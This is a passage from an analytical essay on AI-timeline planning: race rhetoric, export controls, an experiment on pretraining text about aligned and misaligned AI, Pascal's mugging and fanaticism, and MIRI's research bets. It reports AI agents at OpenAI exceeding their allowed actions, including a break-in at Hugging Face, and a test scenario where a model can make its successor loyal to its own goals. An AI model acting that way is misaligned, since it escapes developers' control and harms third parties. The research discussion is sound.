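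Suppose early arrival has a 30% probability and a 50% risk of catastrophe, while late arrival has a 70% probability and a 20% risk. The total risk is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29%. A project that cuts the early risk by 2 points, to 48%, lowers the total by 0.6 points. But if the project also raises the probability of early arrival by 1 point, that point carries a 48% risk instead of a 20% risk. This adds 0.28 points to the total and cancels about half the gain.

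| Change in the chance of early arrival | Total risk | Gain from the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point lower | 28.1% | 0.88 points |
| None | 28.4% | 0.60 points |
| 1 point higher | 28.7% | 0.32 points |
| 2.1 points higher | 29.0% | About zero |
| 3 points higher | 29.2% | −0.24 points |

The problem also applies to small projects, because their good and bad effects may both be small. With these numbers, a project that cuts early risk by a hundredth of a point has no net benefit if it also raises the chance of early arrival by the same amount.

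The break-even point depends on how much more dangerous early arrival is. If the late risk were 45% instead of 20%, the project could raise the chance of early arrival by 20 points before its gain vanished. But the gain would vanish with an increase of only about 0.9 points if a future without catastrophe were worth 1.5 times as much after late arrival. That ratio is roughly what MacAskill estimated for 2035 compared with 2027.

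If the 30% chance of early arrival is spread evenly over five years, and the chance per month is similar just afterwards, then bringing AI forward by one month raises the chance of early arrival by half a percentage point. The project in the table would therefore stop being worthwhile if it sped up the whole field by a little more than four months.

### Talk of a race

People have worried for years that describing AI as a race could help start one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also noted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) made a similar complaint about the phrase "AI arms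 race".

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, explain how talk of an AI race could start one. One country invests heavily because it believes it is in a race. Its rival sees the investment as a threat and invests more, which the first country takes as proof that it was right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma.

In the United States, talk of an AI race has accompanied demands for faster development and lighter regulation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both main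 American parties accept that AI policy must prevent China from dominating the field.

This doesn't show how much the talk has sped up AI. Without it, companies that want less regulation would have other arguments, and they would still be competing with each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, they might have moved nearly as fast without any mention of China.

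The evidence from China also complicates the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Transformer notes that the country's main AI blueprint doesn't mention AGI and that its government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Critics use these facts to argue that the race is largely imaginary. The facts also suggest that nine years of race talk have not yet provoked China into racing, since American fears of losing such a race date from 2017. Rendall and colleagues worry that this may still happen.

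The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees about the present, describing two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Even if he is right, talk of a race may have caused the one between superpowers or only described it.

Race talk may also make AI more dangerous without changing when it arrives. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, reported in Transformer, but it illustrates why planners should consider how their actions affect the risk within each scenario as well as the scenario's probability.

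### Aschenbrenner's essay

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph (Fortune, 2025), is the best-known case of planning for AGI's early arrival in a way that might hasten it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, self-published it in June 2024. According to Lawfare's summary, he argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy infrastructure so that the United States would get there before China.

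Aschenbrenner thought this would also help with safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could spend some of it on alignment at the critical moment. His plan would therefore make early arrival more likely but, if it worked, less dangerous. If racing raised the chance of early arrival from 30% to 50% in the example above, the lead would have to cut the risk under early arrival from 50% to 38% just to keep the total risk at 29%.

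Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would improve safety this much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then persuade or force China to accept a safety regime. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator within the United States.

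Aschenbrenner's influence on policy is hard to measure. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government set up a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. The timing suggests the essay may have helped. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

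A recommendation also doesn't necessarily become policy. Trump's advisers disagree about whether AGI is close, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI harmful. The administration has loosened some controls on selling chips to China, which a government that believed the essay would be unlikely to do.

Aschenbrenner may have had more effect on investors. He started a fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and mostly invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is less than 1% the size of the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres, and buying shares from other investors doesn't directly build anything. He may also have persuaded people with much more money to invest, which would matter more than his own fund.

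Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about large language models, makes a broader accusation in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who warned that AI would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival. This is plausible, especially for listeners who heard that AGI was close but not why it might be dangerous. But the companies also said that AGI was close, and they had far larger audiences.

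A planner should count only the change that she or her field caused. If talk of imminent AGI raised the chance of early arrival by 5 points, but nine tenths of that increase would have happened without the AI safety field, the field's share is half a point. That would add 0.15 points to the total risk in the example, a quarter of what the 2-point safety project removes. If the field's share were half instead of a tenth, it would add 0.75 points and outweigh the project. Nobody has a good way to decide between these figures, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the field.

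### Companies and research that speed up AI

People who found an AI company for safety reasons usually argue that someone else will build the technology soon, so careful people should be among the leaders. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left it to found Anthropic. Anyone who argues this way is treating the second term of the formula as zero, because they assume that the new company changes who builds advanced AI but not when.

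One reason for doubt is that progress at one company speeds up progress at others. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Competitors can also train on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A careful company can therefore help less careful ones advance even if it never publishes its methods.

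But fast copying might also mean that several groups were already close to the same discovery, in which case removing one of them would delay AI very little. The four months between the two reasoning models don't show how long DeepSeek would have needed without o1.

Safety research can have the same side effect. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A researcher who develops such a technique has to compare the risk it removes with the time it takes away. On the earlier figures, a technique that cuts early risk by 2 points is worth having if it brings AI forward by one month, but not by six. Researchers can try to estimate the reduction in risk by testing models, but the time lost depends on how soon someone would have developed the technique for commercial reasons.

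Even policies that seem safe on any timeline may make early AI more likely. In *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, separates policies that are useful whenever AI arrives from those that people would regret if it came late. He includes independent testing of AI systems in the first group, along with investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation. More chips and power could make AI arrive sooner, so those investments are free of regret only if they have little effect on the date.

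Clark's second group includes very strict security at AI companies and compulsory tests before release. He worries that these would slow progress and cause a backlash if AI turned out to be far away. But if early arrival is more dangerous, some of that slowing is a benefit. In the example, each percentage point of probability that moves from early to late arrival lowers the total risk by about 0.3 percentage points. A planner who leaves out this term will undervalue policies that slow AI and overvalue those that speed it up.

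### Export controls that may backfire later

Preparing for early arrival can also make late arrival worse, without changing how likely either one is. Ord's example is the Biden administration's October 2022 controls on chip exports to China. The officials who drafted them knew China might respond by building a stronger chip industry of its own, but Ord writes in his Forethought essay that they were focused on shorter timelines. China will have had little time to catch up if AI comes in 2027, but much more if it comes in 2035.

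The evidence so far fits his worry without confirming it. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) describes Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to the best American ones and as a homegrown alternative for countries that can't get Western technology. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. According to IT Brief New Zealand's report of a debate, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem is chip bans, not a lack of money. If so, the controls are slowing Chinese companies now, as their designers intended. But such a damaging shortage is also a strong reason to build a domestic industry, so the controls could succeed in the 2020s and still fail in the 2030s.

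A slight increase in risk in the late scenario is enough to make the controls a mistake. Suppose they cut risk in the early scenario by 2 points and raise it in the late scenario by 1 point. With the same probabilities as before, they remove 0.6 points of overall risk through the early scenario and add 0.7 through the late one.

Taylor's rough estimates for 2035 suggest one way this could happen. In them, extreme concentration of power is 40 percentage points more likely if China gains a decisive advantage than if the United States does. Controls that shifted 10 points of probability from an American advantage to a Chinese one would therefore raise that risk by 4 points.

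Nobody knows what China would have done without the controls. It announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it might have invested heavily in chips anyway. The controls are responsible only for the extra effort they provoked. They may also have effects outside the chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

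### Warnings that prevent what they describe

A warning can also make its scenario less likely. If people hear that dangerous AI may arrive soon and slow its development, the warning moves probability from early to late arrival and lowers the total risk.

There were prominent attempts to do this in September 2026. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two years earlier, he had contributed to the race narrative himself by promoting a strategy in which democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to keep up. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite his administration among critics who say that regulation would help competitors. People had long used the same argument to justify faster development.

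OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that year, as Axios reported in August, and announced a wider pause in September, according to the Associated Press. Both pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents went beyond what the company allowed, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pauses are better evidence that accidents can slow AI than that forecasts can. Earlier warnings may have made OpenAI quicker to treat the incidents as serious, but it might have reacted the same way without them.

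Short pauses also have little effect on the date. If the whole field stopped for two weeks, the chance of early arrival in the example would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the total risk by less than a tenth. One company pausing while its rivals continue would probably achieve less. In November, despite the pauses, the AI Futures forecasters settled on 2027 as the date if nobody deliberately slows development.

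That condition matters when people judge a forecast. If governments slow AI because of a warning and nothing dramatic happens in 2027, the forecast may have been right about what would have happened otherwise, or it may have been wrong, and the two cases look alike. Suppose a warning lowers the chance of early arrival from 30% to 25%. Out of 100 cases, AI then arrives late in 75, and in 70 of those it would have arrived late anyway. So if AI arrives late, there is only a 1 in 15 chance that the warning was the reason, even though the warning lowered the total risk by 1.5 points.

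People who gave the warning would therefore have trouble claiming credit for a late arrival, and could still lose credibility as Ord fears. Clark notes the more direct risk that publicising a particular misuse of AI might give somebody the idea.

### Text about misaligned AI in training data

Warnings might also affect AI systems, because language models learn from text that includes stories and research about AI turning against people. Researchers can test this effect, unlike those of race talk or export controls, by training several models on different text and comparing them.

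In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards. They trained the baseline on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

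The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those. The researchers used the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

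| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. This is weak evidence that one more warning makes future models worse. Filtering had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 45% to 31%, but it removed most discussion of AI and not only warnings, so this result doesn't show how much the warnings contributed. A model that chose at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the baseline's 45% is little evidence that it had learned to imitate bad AI.

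The extra text about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the new questions. Much of it remained after further training meant to make the models safe and helpful. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model made misaligned choices on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had seen extra examples of good behaviour.

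After the further training, the model with extra text about misaligned AI unexpectedly made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. This may be because a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly is easier to train out of it. The order of training seems to matter, though, because some versions that saw the bad examples only near the end of their initial training stayed more misaligned afterwards.

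Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simple and their models are much less capable than the best ones. They also couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. A model that picks the misaligned answer in a short test may not behave badly when it has real tasks and tools, and a larger model with more safety training may respond differently.

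The experiment gives little reason to withhold a warning, because developers can filter text or add examples of good behaviour whatever other people write. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also lowered the models' average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, so this safety technique seems unlikely to bring advanced AI any closer.

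## When the argument becomes a bet on tiny probabilities

Most of the projects in these calculations change the total risk by a percentage point or less, and one person's share of a project may be a thousandth of that. Someone who spends a career on AI safety will therefore almost certainly not be the one who prevents a catastrophe. The work can still be worth doing under leverage weighting, because a catastrophe would be so bad. Critics worry that if high enough stakes can make up for any improbability, anyone can persuade the planner to do anything by claiming that the stakes are higher.

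### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation, and even the far smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. Hardly anyone would believe him. But whatever small probability one gives his threat, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 lives still gives an enormous number of expected deaths, so someone who maximises expected value should pay.

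A natural defence is that bigger promises are harder to believe. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tests this in a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming back with ten times the money in his wallet, but a much lower chance of coming back with 2,000 times as much. So the mugger offers happy days of life instead, which he claims he can supply by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet, because the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one to him.

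The defence works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the prize grows. Yudkowsky worried that it doesn't. A standard way of assigning probabilities favours hypotheses with short descriptions, and 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe. A slightly longer threat can multiply the prize by far more than it reduces the probability.

Philosophers call the acceptance of such bets *fanaticism*. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any certain finite good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain good. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit.

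### Three probabilities

Elliott Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) rejects the common reply that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because catastrophe is likely. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or everyone goes to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for a wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

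A planner needs to distinguish three probabilities: that her scenario is real, that it ends in catastrophe if she does nothing, and that her effort changes the outcome. Whether her bet is a long shot depends only on the third. That probability can't exceed the chance that the scenario is real and would end in catastrophe without her, but it can be far lower.

The table applies this to three invented cases. An average member of the AI safety field prepares for early arrival. A schemer has a plan that can work only if a chain of unlikely assumptions holds. A small contributor has an effect of 1 in 10 million in a scenario that will probably happen, much like a voter in a large election.

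| Case | Scenario is real | Catastrophe follows without the effort | Effort prevents that catastrophe | Overall chance of changing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field member | 25% | 40% | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 150,000 |
| Schemer | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Small contributor | 80% | 40% | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 12.5 million |

The field member's figure of 1 in 15,000 is based on the assumptions that the whole field would cut the risk after early arrival from 40% to 37% and that its members, estimated at about 1,100 in September 2025, share the credit equally. With diminishing returns, one more person would add less than this average.

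Early arrival is 2,500 times as likely as the schemer's scenario, yet the schemer is three times as likely to change the result as someone preparing for early arrival. That comparison assumes her plan has a 50% chance of success if all her assumptions hold, and untested plans rarely deserve that much confidence. If the plan's chance of success is 2% instead, her overall chance of changing the result falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1.25 million.

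Thornley thinks one person's chance of making a difference is high enough that AI safety work isn't a bet on tiny probabilities. He argues that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so their chances are "way higher than 1 in a bajillion". Every probability in the table is also far higher than that, so his argument doesn't help a planner work out which row applies to her.

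Efforts can also backfire. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a reader pointed out that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it, and Thornley agreed that both count. If someone has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 11 million chance of causing one, she lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 110 million. She would have to know both chances very accurately to be confident that she was helping.

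### When leverage weighting has the same structure

Comparisons between AI scenarios usually don't involve astronomical numbers. If a planner measures leverage in points of takeover risk, it can't exceed 100 points, because the most a project can do is turn certain catastrophe into certain safety. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can therefore add at most 0.01 points to a project's expected impact, however the scenario is described. The mixed project in the first section was worth 1 point, a hundred times as much.

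The limit disappears if she also lets the value of the future vary without bound between scenarios. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many happy lives. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A planner who weighted AI scenarios in this way would neglect the likely ones and prepare for whichever scenario had strange physics that allowed the most people.

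The same problem can arise when someone compares AI work with another way of doing good. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. On the figures in the table, the field member would save about 53,000 lives in expectation, the schemer 160,000 and the small contributor 640. Wilkinson cites a GiveWell estimate that preventing a young child's death from malaria cost about $3,710. Someone who gave $10,000 a year for 40 years would save about 108 children at that price.

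All three therefore do better than the donor without counting anyone who isn't yet born. The small contributor does only six times better, so if she has overestimated her effect sixfold, she might as well donate. As long as discovering such an error would change her mind, she isn't being fanatical. She starts to reason like the mugger's victim if, each time the probability is lowered, she counts more future people to make up for it. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger exploits this reasoning, using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

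### Small chances that add up

A commenter on Thornley's post gave another reason to treat AI work differently from the offer in the alley. Suppose the stranger's offer is one of a vast number of similar actions that together would certainly change the result. Someone who refused each one because its own chance of making a difference was tiny would keep some wallets but let everyone go to hell.

The field member and the small contributor are in this position. The 1,100 members of the field together lower the overall chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. If 100,000 people each had the small contributor's effect, and the effects added up, they would lower it by 0.8 points.

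The schemer's efforts don't add up in the same way. However many people join her, they can't lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.004 points, because the plan does nothing if her assumptions are false. A funder could still back 1,000 such plans, each relying on a different set of assumptions. If no two sets could both be true, the plans would cover 10% of the possibilities. Her plan might then deserve a small grant even though she would be unwise to stake her career on it.

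*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people already act on chances of one in a million. Pilots train for engine failure even though it causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. But airlines make millions of flights a year, so the training very probably saves lives over time. That makes aviation a good precedent for the field member and the small contributor, but not for the schemer.

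The argument from adding up works best as advice to a group, because one person's decision doesn't make the other 99,999 follow. Another commenter said that people who reply that catastrophe is likely are usually discussing what governments should do and assuming that governments could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted that assumption for governments but not for individuals.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism

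Most people would keep their wallets, but it is hard to find a general theory that permits this. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

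Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first must reject some trade in the series, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if it rejects such a trade however large the prize, and *reckless* if it accepts every trade. Recklessness is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.

Timidity also has odd implications for uncertain prizes. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a win saves ten times as many lives in 99% of cases and one fewer in the other 1%. This looks like a great improvement. After 1,000 such changes, a win saves an astronomical number of people in 99% of cases and nobody in the rest. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, and on a timid theory the raffle may be no better than it was at the start.

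The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. The future of humanity could then be worth only so many times as much as the people alive today, and adding more people to that future would eventually stop improving the bet. But this makes the value of an action depend on events it can't affect. If enough good lives had existed in distant galaxies long ago, the total might already be near the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost no value. Reckless theories also have problems, such as preferring any chance of infinite value, however small, to any finite value that is certain.

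Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it. He distrusts the intuition against it because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism face a dilemma. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, their choices must be either inconsistent between high and low stakes or absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability.

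The main objection to Wilkinson's view is still that it implies we should let someone die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a better outcome. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats such verdicts as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. According to a *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position, on which rationality requires neither the fanatical choice nor its opposite. A planner who accepts this position can decline a bet on a tiny probability without claiming that everyone else should.

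### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton (2019) argues that people may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. One of his reasons, as Wilkinson reports it, is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion bet until it succeeds. Wilkinson accepts that this reason has some force for choices about one's own life, but thinks it has less in ethics. How well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and if they all took such bets, some would succeed.

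This answer suits charities that make many independent bets. Efforts to prevent an AI takeover mostly concern one event, so people can't count on luck averaging out across those efforts. Small contributors have to rely on their contributions adding up instead.

Another argument for a threshold, from Nicholas Smith, is that nobody can estimate probabilities exactly, so a usable rule must let people treat very small ones as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would then apply to the rule with the threshold, so people should also be free to ignore anything below twice the threshold, then three times, until they may ignore everything.

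A more immediate problem with a threshold, for anyone planning with scenarios, is that a scenario's probability depends on how finely she describes it. For example, the chance of early arrival within two and a half years might be 25%, and the threshold might be one in a million.

| Description of the scenario | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| AI arrives within two and a half years | 1 in 4 |
| It arrives on a particular day in that period | 1 in 3,650 |
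| One of five companies builds it on that day | 1 in 18,000 |
| That company uses one of 100 possible designs | 1 in 1.8 million |

These figures are averages and assume the chances are spread evenly. Every description in the last row is below the threshold, so a planner who listed her scenarios in that much detail would ignore all of them and plan as if early arrival were impossible, even though nothing about AI had changed. She would rule out late arrival in the same way. And if she combined the schemer's plan with enough others like it, the chance that one of them works would be high enough to count, also without any change in AI.

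Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called *tail discounting*, though they think it also has implausible results. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, such as the worst and best millionth of the probability, except to break ties. Dividing early arrival into days then makes no difference, because the outcomes keep their places in the ranking and their combined probability stays the same. Bostrom's Pascal can keep his wallet, because 1,000 quadrillion happy days would be at the extreme top of his ranking and so would be ignored.

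But tail discounting doesn't rule out AI safety work, however small one person's effect. If the overall chance of catastrophe is 30%, catastrophe and survival are both far too likely to ignore, so an action that shifts a 1 in 12.5 million chance from catastrophe to survival counts in full. Under tail discounting, Thornley's passer-by should likewise pay the stranger, because heaven and hell each have about a 50% chance.

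One can refuse the stranger only by applying the threshold to the chance that one's own action makes a difference. That fits Thornley's point about which probability matters. It also means that each of 100,000 people may ignore their own contribution, even if all the contributions together would lower the risk by 0.8 points.

### The leverage penalty

Another approach keeps expected value theory but adjusts the probabilities for leverage, meaning the number of people whose fate one person controls. According to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, and Yudkowsky later developed it.

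If *N* people exist, only a few of them can each decide what happens to all *N*. Before looking at any evidence about her own position, a person should therefore put her chance of being one of those few at roughly 1 in *N*. If the mugger multiplies the number of lives by a thousand, that chance falls by a factor of a thousand, so the expected number of lives saved stays about the same.

Yudkowsky saw a serious objection. Suppose the mugger claims to control a googolplex of lives, a number with a googol (10¹⁰⁰) zeros, and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. The starting probability is so low that nothing a person could see in a lifetime would make the claim credible. A physicist whose equations implied that the universe could support a googolplex of people would also have to reject them, however well they fitted the data. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this but knew of no better solution.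 *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?* defends penalising large payoffs but concedes that the method can still recommend some long shots.

The objection matters less for AI because the numbers are much smaller. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived on Earth so far. A random century of life then has about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of belonging to someone in that position. But if nearly everyone else lives later and elsewhere, the experience of living on Earth now is just as rare, and a person who looks around and finds herself here has strong enough evidence to overcome the penalty. What remains is the ordinary question of how much one person on Earth can do. (If simulations of this period are common, her surroundings are weaker evidence, and her expected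 influence is smaller.)

### What each view implies for the three cases

The table uses the same invented figures as before. "Counts" means the view lets the planner include the small chance in her calculation. She still has to compare it with her other options.

| View | Field member | Schemer | Small contributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fanaticism | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Upper limit on value | Counts, but extra future people eventually add little | Same | Same |
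| Ignore scenarios below 1 in 1,000 | Counts, unless she divides the scenario | Ignored, unless she groups it with others | Counts, unless she divides the scenario |
| Tail discounting | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Ignore personal effects below 1 in a million | Counts | Counts at 50% success, ignored at 2% | Ignored |
| Leverage penalty | Counts | Counts as far as evidence supports the assumptions | Counts |

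Preparing for early arrival, which has a 25% probability, does well on every view, provided the planner doesn't split the scenario into pieces and apply a threshold to each one. That probability is ordinary, and the field's combined effect is large enough to matter even without counting future generations. The planner's own effect is small, but she would need a threshold stricter than 1 in 150,000 to ignore it.

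The small contributor's case depends on whether she applies a probability threshold to her own effect or to the combined effect of everyone doing similar work. If she ignores personal effects below one in a million, she should also ignore a 1 in 10 million chance that her vote decides an election. Someone who votes to affect the result can't consistently use that threshold to dismiss her AI work. She can still decline the work because she could do more good elsewhere, which is plausible when her advantage over a malaria donor is only sixfold.

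The recommendations vary most for the schemer. On her own figures, her plan has a higher expected value than the field member's job because it is three times as likely to prevent the same catastrophe. If the plan's chance of success is really 2%, the job is more than eight times as good. A fanatic with the corrected figure would take the job, but would leave it for a scheme far less likely to succeed if the future at stake were sufficiently larger. The leverage penalty would lower the probability of securing that future as its size grew, while an upper limit on value would eventually stop a larger future from counting for more.

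## What became of bets on a single scenario

Some people in AI safety have staked years of work on one view of how AI would develop, and a few of those bets are old enough to examine. In four of the six cases below, they expected AI to take a particular form or thought it might come soon. In the other two, they needed enough time for slow work to produce results. Most of the evidence comes from the people who made the bets, and nobody seems to have published a systematic review.

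### MIRI and new foundations for AI

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on mathematical theory. Its first technical agenda, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, claimed that theoretical research could already make it easier to design aligned systems later. MIRI explained the assumption behind this in a 2016 appeal to donors. Nate Soares, then its executive director, was fairly pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless people found methods with a better theoretical basis than machine learning. He thought people could align only a small fraction of the many possible AI designs, and he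 wanted the first generally intelligent systems to use one of those.

MIRI chose this scenario partly because it believed the assumption and partly because it thought its efforts would matter more there. Soares was very unsure how AI would develop, but he sketched for donors a course of events that he found fairly probable *if* the outcome was good. This is close to the rule of assuming success. But MIRI had a second agenda for a worse case, with little time left and AI systems not much more principled than the deep learning of 2016.

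In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI's staff gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability than they had a year or two earlier, and concluded that AGI was now more likely to resemble existing machine learning. Yet a main theme of their next research programme, described in MIRI's *2018 Update*, was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections. They thought a system built on principles like existing ones would be too opaque to align, even after major progress in making it robust. If they were right, they could do little to help in the scenario they now considered more likely, so it deserved little of their technical effort.

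The plan also depended on AI developers using the results. MIRI hoped to pass on what it had learned before anyone built AGI. But it didn't expect its methods to match machine learning in efficiency or ease of use, so a company in a hurry would have had little commercial reason to use them.

MIRI's spending rose from about $1.75 million in 2016 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, though some of the 2020 spending went to moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI kept most of the new research private, partly to avoid hastening AGI, so outsiders couldn't check its progress.

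In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether it failed because they had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was flawed. Part of the trouble was that progress seemed too slow given how soon AGI might come. Some staff left because the work that suited them had ended, while others tried to rescue the project.

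MIRI's earlier scorecards show why interim progress was a poor guide. Soares rated each year's results from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and compared them with his predictions.

| Research area | 2015: predicted, actual | 2016: predicted, actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
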